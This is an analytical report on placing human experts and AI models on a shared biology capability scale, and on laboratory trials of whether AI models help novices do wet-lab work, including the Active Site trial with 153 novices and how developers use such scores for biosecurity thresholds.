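The Lab collected human scores from published work and sorted the people into groups. Average humans are crowd workers and other non-specialists. Skilled generalists have advanced education in a different field, and domain experts have PhD-level or professional expertise in the subject. Top performers are elite individuals such as medal-winning mathematicians. Committee scores come from a team or a majority vote.

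| Group | Capability | Human scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | ScienceQA 88%, MMLU 35% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GSM8K 97%, OSWorld 72%, MATH Level 5 40%, GPQA Diamond 22% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | MMLU 90%, GPQA Diamond 81% and 70% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | PRBench Finance 80%, FrontierMath 35% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH Level 5 90% |

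The Lab refitted the scale after changing the set of benchmarks, so its values differ a little from those of Ho and colleagues. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, had a capability of 2.81, compared with 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.54, the same as the domain experts. The Lab fitted a straight line to the leading models' values and estimated that models passed domain experts in May 2025 and would reach top performers around October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

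That interval leaves out any uncertainty about the top performers' value of 4.53. The Lab's dates imply that leading models gain about 0.07 units a month, so an error of 0.5 in that value would move the crossing by about seven months, outside the interval. An error of that size is quite possible, because the value depends on two scores, one from a top player at working out locations from images and the other from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

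Both scored 90%, which is close to the ceiling, where scores measure capability less precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple model of the ECI to estimate that a score of 50% on the hardest FrontierMath problems would locate an AI model to within 0.75 ECI points, but a score of 95% only to within 4 points.

None of the five groups would meet Epoch AI's minimum of four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Skilled generalists and domain experts come closest, with three such scores each. One of the generalists' scores comes from a single computer science student, and two of the domain experts' scores come from the same test. The committee's 80% on PRBench Finance is the rate at which human experts agreed with one another, not a test score.

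### Why average people came out above experts

The Lab removed eight of the paper's 38 benchmarks to get the groups into the expected order. The eight were ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. Most of them test common sense or pose abstract puzzles, tasks that are easy for people and have historically been hard for models. With the eight included, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

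Two things combine to cause this. First, nearly all the scores come from models, so they almost entirely determine a benchmark's estimated difficulty. A puzzle that most models fail counts as hard, even if any adult can solve it. Second, average humans took many of those puzzles and did well, while domain experts took none of them and had scores only on advanced tests.

Here is a small made-up example with one science test and one puzzle test. Models do somewhat worse on the puzzles, so the fit gives the puzzle test a difficulty of 2.5 and the science test a difficulty of 2. Both have a slope of 1. Novices take only the puzzles and score 90%. Experts take only the science test and score 65%. The one-axis formula then gives:

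$$C_{\text{novices}} = 2.5 + \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 4.7 \qquad\qquad C_{\text{experts}} = 2 + \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 2.6$$

The novices are two units ahead. Now suppose that somebody tests both groups on everything, and the experts score 95% on the puzzles while the novices score 5% on the science test. With the difficulties held fixed, a least-squares fit gives these values:

| Scores in the fit | Novices | Experts |
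|---|---|---|
| Only the test each group took at first | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Adding the experts' 95% on the puzzles | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Also adding the novices' 5% on the science test | 2.1 | 3.9 |

Everyone's ability stays the same from row to row. The experts are better than the novices on both tests, but the fit can't show this without the novices' score on the hard test.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran a similar experiment on its real data. Wherever average humans had scored above 90%, it assumed that generalists and experts would score 100%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average humans, but average humans still ranked higher than they should have. The Lab attributed this to the scores it had not filled in for average people on hard benchmarks. The same kind of gap keeps the novices on top in the second row of the example.

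Even with complete data, a single number wouldn't describe the novices well. A capability of 2.1 predicts scores of about 53% on the science test and 40% on the puzzles, but the novices actually score 5% and 90%. A single scale is a reasonable approximation for models because they tend to score lowest on the same tests. People score lowest on different tests, so adding them to the table makes the approximation much less accurate.

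### Four skills instead of one

In the September version, each test-taker has four abilities. The expected score of test-taker $t$ on benchmark $b$ has roughly this form:

$$\text{expected score}(t,b) = g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4}\lambda_{bk}\,\theta_{tk} - d_b\Big)$$

Here $\theta_{tk}$ is the test-taker's ability in skill $k$, and the loading $\lambda_{bk}$ is how much that skill counts on the benchmark. $g_b$ is the score from guessing, and $d_b$ is the level the weighted abilities must reach for a score halfway between guessing and perfect. In the small example, the novices can now have a high ability for puzzles and a low one for science, so the formula can reproduce both of their scores.

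The formula does not define the skills, so the Lab ran the fit and then named each skill after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Skill | Benchmarks that define it | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP biology and chemistry, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
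| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old question sets | Below people, but no leading model took the tests |

The last row also results from missing scores. By mid-2024, models already scored around 90% on most of the old question sets, and testers then stopped using those sets. The people in the fit are ahead of those older models, but how they compare with current models is unknown.

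The Lab had too little data to estimate extra skills reliably. Only 6% of the cells in its table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score. The average test-taker had about six scores, from which the fit had to estimate four abilities. Many combinations of skills and loadings therefore explained the scores equally well, and repeated runs produced two different sets of skills.

The Lab added two assumptions to get a stable answer. The first is that a domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist in every skill, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. The second is a mild expectation that each release in a model family improves on the one before, by more when the gap between releases is longer. The ten runs still disagreed about the skills with only the first assumption, but they all agreed once the Lab added the second.

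Six of the ten runs gave the results in the table. The other four explained the scores at least as well, but placed the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on agentic work and 0.7 higher on fluid intelligence. On scientific knowledge, the average shift was only 0.04. In these four runs, leading models are still below average humans on fluid intelligence and will soon pass every human group on agentic work.

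This suggests that on a biology index, experts' position on knowledge tests would be fairly stable, but their position on agentic tests would remain uncertain until many more people had taken them. The Lab's human positions on agentic work are based on only a handful of measurements. SecureBio's agentic suites also have little human data, with at most 13 experts on any task.

The ordering assumption makes the fit rank experts above generalists regardless of the data, so that ranking in the September results isn't a finding. Biologists could also reasonably object to part of the assumption, because a virologist may be worse than an engineer at visual puzzles.

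Another problem for biology is that the formula adds the weighted skills, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. That seems wrong for a task like ABC-Bench's robot program, where knowing biology can't make up for being unable to write Python. The Lab tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fit did not converge. The formula predicted scores that the Lab had held back much better with four skills than with one. Only about a tenth of that improvement came from the two assumptions, so they mainly made the answer stable.

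### What the WMDP comparison measures

The September data contain human scores on several biology tests. On WMDP's biology questions, people with PhDs in the field scored 60.5% and the best model 87.5%. On its chemistry questions, the figures were 43.3% and 80.9%. The Lab took these human scores from RAND. So the 60% often quoted as WMDP's expert baseline applies only to its biology questions.

Every model from 2023 onwards ranked above the human groups on scientific knowledge. The Lab thinks this is because the tests reward broad recall across a field more than the ability to do science. This makes sense, since few people would claim that 2023 models were better scientists than people with doctorates.

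The breadth of a test can greatly affect how an expert compares with a model. Suppose a test covers ten specialities equally, and a biologist gets 90% of the questions right in her own speciality and 57% in the other nine, for a total of about 60%. A model that gets 87.5% right in every speciality beats her by 27 points overall, even though she scores higher in her own speciality. Epoch AI's *FAQ* similarly warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain.

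Breadth is a weaker explanation for the models' lead on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), because SecureBio gave each virologist questions from their declared areas of expertise and the best models still scored higher. A biology index that used both tests would mix comparisons with specialists tested in their own specialities and comparisons with specialists tested across a whole field.

The Lab's claim that models have passed *every* human group on scientific knowledge is less well supported than the comparison with PhDs. The only human scores for top performers in the September data are from GeoBench and from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and neither is a science test. The Lab therefore inferred where top performers fall on the science scale from other skills and its own assumptions. Their position doesn't show how an outstanding scientist would do on WMDP or GPQA.

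### Is "expert level" the right name?

A reader of the March post objected that its claims "clearly aren't true", because average people, skilled generalists and experts all still have jobs. The reader thought the labels obscured a simpler finding, already clear from METR's work on time horizons, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. Laura Domenech, a research fellow at the Lab, replied that the post had said that matching experts on a benchmark doesn't mean replacing them at work, but conceded that its summary may have been too brief about this. She also defended the label, saying that real experts took these benchmarks, with limited time, and did worse than leading models.

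The point about jobs doesn't refute the Lab's claim, since a job includes much that the benchmarks leave out, such as ambiguous problems and work that takes months. But Domenech's defence doesn't cover all the data. The 90% on MMLU that helped set the domain experts' value is an estimate based on the 95th percentile of student results, not a score from experts who took the test. In September the Lab moved that score to a new group of high-school top performers. It also moved the olympiad medallist from the top performers to the domain experts. On BioLP-bench, it counted people with a bachelor's degree and laboratory experience as domain experts.

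These changes may all be improvements, but they show that the labels depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. Scores also vary within a label. The two groups of domain experts who took GPQA Diamond scored 81% and 70%. The claim "Gemini 2.5 Pro has reached the level of a domain expert" is therefore much less informative than it seems. A statement such as "the best model scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, and people with PhDs in the subject scored 81.2%" is longer, but it doesn't depend on how an analyst grouped the test-takers.

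The label is a little easier to defend in biology, because "molecular biologist" is a narrower category than "domain expert", which in the Lab's data includes a mathematician and a chemist. The experts' position on the scale still depends heavily on the choice of test. A fit based on LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA would put experts about level with o3, while a fit based on the VCT, with a slope of 0.1 on the ECI scale, would put them about 10 points below o3. Different people took the two tests, so a single "expert biologist" fitted to both scores would match neither group.

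### Data that would put biologists on a biology index

Beginners' scores on hard tests are the most useful of the missing scores, and one study has collected some. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports how ten people with no scientific background did on questions from SecureBio's tests. With the internet but no AI, these novices scored well below the experts. The table adds GPT-5.5's scores and gives the gaps in log-odds.

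| | Virology (VCT) | Human pathogens (HPCT) |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet only | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Experts | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 64.7% |
| Gap between novices and experts | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Gap between experts and GPT-5.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

On both tests, GPT-5.5 is about as far above the experts as the experts are above people who never studied science. This comparison is easier to grasp than an index value, which shows what human reference points could add to a dashboard. The result is rough, because there were only ten novices and a score of 5% on a test of this format may include some lucky guesses. The two tests also share a scoring rule and much of their subject matter, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

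Placing human experts soundly on the same scale as models would require the same people to take several tests. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab calls for testing experts on easy and medium benchmarks and average participants on hard ones, so that the human groups take overlapping sets of benchmarks, as models do. In biology, virologists, biology students and people from other fields could all answer questions from WMDP, ProtocolQA, the VCT and World Class Biology. Each biologist should also answer some questions outside their speciality. Comparing their scores inside and outside it would show how much of a model's lead comes from breadth of knowledge.

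Fitting each person separately would be better than fitting a group average. The index could then show how much biologists vary, which a single "expert" line hides, and nobody would have to decide in advance who counts as a top performer.

The main obstacle is the time experts need to answer the questions. Experts in Zhang and colleagues' data had 15 to 30 minutes for each question on the written tests, so the 322 questions of the VCT would take one person between 80 and 161 hours. Testers can reduce this by giving experts a smaller, well-chosen set of questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied item response theory to 192 AI models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and could predict the models' performance from 1% to 3% of the questions. At 1%, an expert would answer about 50 questions, which would take about 12 to 25 hours.

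Fifty questions would also give a useful estimate of one person's position. For someone who gets 22% of them right, the standard error is about 0.34 in log-odds, a quarter of the gap between the experts and GPT-5.5 on the VCT. With ten questions, it would be 0.76. However, the questions that best separate models may not best separate people, so testers would first have to try a larger set on a small group of biologists.

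Much of the statistical work already exists. The tasks that Ellison and colleagues found still informative about models are natural candidates for a shared human test. BenchMIRT, a method from the AI research institute Ai2, estimates several skills from answers to individual questions, whereas the Lab had only each benchmark's overall score. Fitting a similar model to answers from a few dozen biologists and as many beginners could test whether experts are better in every skill, which the Lab had to assume.

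## Whether scores predict laboratory work: critiques and trials, 2025 to 2026

Scoring biologists on the same scale as models would show which answer questions better, but not whether a person using a model can get an experiment to work. In their 2025 review of AI companies' tests, Ho and Berg found little evidence about laboratory work. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The rest were mostly red teaming, in which testers probe a model for harmful behaviour, and trials in which people wrote plans. The companies had few tests in common beyond the three public question sets.

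Anthropic disclosed the most, reporting ten tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Meta said little about its tests of Llama 4 except that they included red teaming. But Anthropic's account was still hard to interpret. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without the model. Anthropic put performance with only the internet at 25% and set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that, or 125%. Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether scores above 100% were possible, because Anthropic had not published the grading scheme. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk thresholds for individual tests.

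Some of this secrecy protects dangerous information, but Ho and Berg doubted that this was why harmless details, such as the range of possible scores, were left out. They also pointed out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since a finding of high risk brings extra work and delay.

Low benchmark scores are more informative about risk than high ones, so even full disclosure would not turn a score into a measure of risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model could help a novice in the laboratory. A model that could help would beat the experts on a benchmark 95% of the time. A model that couldn't would still beat them 70% of the time, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through an experiment. The chance that the new model could help then falls to 14% if it scores below the experts, but rises only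 to 58% if it scores above them.

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, not from reading the entire internet. Question sets can't test physical skill, but Ho and Berg argue that high scores on other kinds of tacit knowledge still matter. Anyone who thought models were safe because they lacked all tacit knowledge should be less confident than before. Ho and Berg thought that settling the rest of the disagreement would probably require trials in a physical laboratory.

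### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, which began less than two weeks later. Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. The participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models.

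The participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocol. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the team assigned the groups. The team blocked AI tools for the internet group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

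The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous topics. At the start these included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks.

The tasks used low-risk materials to model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA into plasmids (small rings of DNA) and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that succeeded at each task.

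| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The team chose the last row as its main measure before the trial began. Only nine people succeeded on it, five in the internet group and four in the AI group, so one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

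The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group had a higher success rate and succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance in the full sample ($P = 0.059$). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group. But the team tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. If the models had no effect and the four tests were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

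Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group completed each step except the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who fails an early step can't complete a later one. It still suggests that the models helped people to get started and to get further, even if few finished.

### The estimate of 1.4 times per task

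Because so few people finished the core tasks, the team decided after the trial to also combine the evidence from all five tasks. The statistical model allows the effect of AI to differ between tasks but assumes that the effects come from a common distribution, so evidence from cell culture, where many people succeeded, also informs the estimates for the harder tasks. The model also gives each participant a skill level, which is sensible because success was concentrated in a few people. Judging by the percentages, nine people in the internet group produced the virus, and five of those nine also completed the other core tasks.

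For the core tasks together, the model estimates that the success rate with AI is 1.32 times the rate without it. For a typical task of this kind that the participants had not attempted, the estimate is 1.42 times, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result happens to have the same upper limit.) If 12% of novices could do such a task with the internet alone, about 17% could do it with AI (95% interval 9% to 31%). The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

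This is probably the most useful number from the trial, but it is based on only five tasks, which are very few for estimating how much the effect of AI varies between tasks. The calculation also assumes that a new task would resemble those five.

### What the trial could detect

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the effect is real. When planning the trial, the team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power to detect that difference. Only 6.6% of the internet group completed the tasks, which greatly reduced the power.

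| True effect of AI on the odds of success | Success rate with AI | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 12% | 36% |
| Tripled | 17% | 73% |

The trial is decent evidence against a dramatic benefit from AI, but weak evidence against a moderate one. It still had a fair chance of detecting the difference the team had planned for, which corresponds to odds of success about 2.9 times as high with AI. If AI had only doubled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two times out of three. Detecting a doubling with 90% power would take roughly 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as took part.

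Even this result surprised most people who had made predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 proven forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. Their largest mistake seems to have been overestimating how often novices would succeed without AI, since they predicted only a fairly modest benefit from using it. That should worry people who build biology tests, because they rely on specialists to judge which problems would stop a beginner.

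### Physical skill or bad advice

The obvious explanation for the result is that the models could provide the biological knowledge but not the physical skill, and some of the evidence supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. The AI group's belief that the models were helping weakened between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

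This explanation fits cell culture less well. Cell culture depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor. Hong and colleagues say this was much better than they expected, although they had assumed 53% in their pilot simulations. Novices can apparently learn some tacit skills from videos and practice.

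*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, argues that bad advice was also to blame. It examines cloning. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them. By the trial's original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces. Only 12 went on to make both plasmids, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle.

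But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues worked out from the participants' notebooks what each person had used in their last attempt. Only 33 had used the right pieces, and only 29 of those 33 had also used a suitable method. The success rate in the physical part could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 21%.

If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a correct design and had the same 41% success rate, about 25 would have succeeded, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because those who got the design right may also have been more careful at the bench. More than half of the 29 who started with a correct design still failed. These results suggest that design and bench work were both large obstacles, and that better models could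 remove only the first.

How participants used the models may also have limited their success. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify a problem. However, those who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. VCT questions avoid both problems, because an expert has already described the experiment in the right terms and the grader can judge the reply without help.

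### Large gains on written and computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues found much larger benefits with models from about the same period. Their study had 57 novices and eight sets of questions and tasks, all done on a computer. The ten novices without a scientific background, whose internet-only scores appeared in the comparison with experts, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and some Python experience. They did the longer tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

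Overall, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios.

| Test | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, Fragment Design | 16.7% | 77.8% |
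| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, including the virology and human pathogen tests. On the fourth, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

These gains are large, but much of the benefit may have come from passing on the models' answers. Suppose a novice copies the model's answer on a share $d$ of the questions and does as well as an unaided novice on the rest. With $m$ for the model's score and $n$ for the unaided novice's, the expected score is:

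$$\text{score with AI} = d\,m + (1-d)\,n$$

On the VCT, o3 scored 43.8% and unaided novices 5.1%. A novice who copied o3's answers on 58% of the questions would score about 27.7%, the same as the AI group. The participants used several models and surely did more than copy, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how AI can raise a novice's benchmark score without the novice learning anything. That is much harder in a laboratory, where someone has to carry out the answer. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

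AI made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave both groups the key published paper, so participants had to read information rather than find it. They also left out a required part of the prompt by accident, and the models refused some requests, which may also have affected the result. If supplying the paper did remove AI's advantage, part of the benefit elsewhere came from finding sources faster than a search engine could.

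AI users did very well at Fragment Design, but those in the laboratory trial often failed at cloning, although both tasks involve choosing or designing pieces of DNA on a computer. The tasks and scoring differ, so the results don't contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues' participants had a clearly stated problem and Python experience, whereas the laboratory novices had to work out what the problem was before they could ask about it. A benchmark normally states the problem for the test-taker, so it may leave out one of the hardest parts of the work for a beginner.

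The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The finding does not measure how much better people do with the models' help. Hong and colleagues count the institute's hands-on work among earlier laboratory studies that were either very small or short.

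Test developers are also trying to make benchmarks more like daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built on figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of real results. The new tasks could partly address this problem, though they still test agents rather than people doing laboratory work.

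### What the 2025 trial says about 2026 models

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The models in the Active Site trial are now far behind current ones; GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's general index.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the 2025 transcripts and answer poorly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This seems likely for cloning, where bad advice ruined many people's chance of success, but better model answers do not show that people would get better results.

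The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected slow progress. After seeing the 2025 results, their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. A rise from 5.2% to 7% would mean one or two more people in a group of 77, which a trial of the same size could not detect. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have tended to outpace most forecasters' near-term expectations. A new trial would have to test whether laboratory results will do the same.

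### How trials could make an index predictive

A single trial gives only one point on a graph of laboratory success against index value. To show that the index predicts success, researchers would need trials with models at several index levels, using the same tasks and similar participants. They could then fit a curve such as:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,I$$

Here $P$ is the share of people who succeed with a model whose index value is $I$, and $b$ measures how fast the odds of success rise with the index. If $b$ is close to zero, the index does not predict success in this kind of laboratory work, even if it ranks models well on tests.

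Suppose three groups of 77 novices use models with index values of 140, 150 and 160, and their success rates are 7%, 12% and 20%, respectively. A curve fitted to these results would predict a 31% success rate for a model at 170. But with so few successes, the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 54%, so even 231 participants would give only a rough forecast.

Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by measuring tasks that about half of them complete. A group with a success rate of 55%, as in cell culture, provides about four times as much information about the log-odds of success as a group with a rate of 6.6%. The drawback is that getting the final product requires completing every task, including the hard ones.

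Testing older and newer models side by side would be best. If Active Site repeated the trial each year with only the newest models, participants would also be more used to AI each time, and their improvement would look like improvement in the models. Giving one group an older model would separate the effect of better models from that of participants' experience. Companies withdraw old models, so this might require an open-weight model that researchers can keep. Each group would also have to use only one model, whereas the 2025 participants could switch freely between models with different index values.

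The biology index would then have to predict the results better than the general index or the models' release dates do. All three rise together, so a good fit with the biology index alone would not show that it adds anything. The best test would use models released in the same month with unusually high or low biology scores. A curve fitted to novices' results might also fail for trained biologists, who can spot wrong answers and already have the manual skills.

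METR (2026), which took part in the trial, proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on each new model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. According to METR, adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap because most costs are fixed. METR considers skilled staff the main constraint, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory.

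### How developers use the scores

Companies can't wait that long to decide how to release a model. Ho and Berg describe similar thresholds at the leading companies. OpenAI's "High" level and the level for which Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards both cover models that could meaningfully help people with few resources and a moderate scientific background. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers models that could meaningfully help well-resourced experts.

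In July 2025 OpenAI applied its "High" rating in biology to a new release as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model gave the level of help the rating describes. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Hindustan Times reports that Google also strengthened its precautions that year, and that VCT results influenced the companies' decisions.

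Anthropic now has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups without safeguards in place.

OpenAI's rating can't have been based on the Bio Capabilities Index, which SecureBio launched eleven months later. Anthropic made its 2026 judgement in the month of the launch, but CB-2 is defined by a kind of help, not a score. Without laboratory trials, a company would have no good way to choose a cutoff score. It could use the experts' score, but novices in the Active Site trial gained little from access to models that already beat most virologists on the VCT.

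An index could be more useful for deciding when to run expensive laboratory trials. Google DeepMind once aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of further training. A company could similarly commission a new laboratory trial whenever the highest index score has risen by a fixed amount since the last trial. This assumes only that a large rise in the index makes a change in laboratory results more likely, which is easier to believe than any specific formula for converting index scores into laboratory results.

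METR wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, because safeguards take months to build. It accepts the risk of releasing a model between trials only when the company can strengthen the safeguards later and the likely harm in the meantime is tolerable. A developer can't strengthen the safeguards on an open-weight model after release, because it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.
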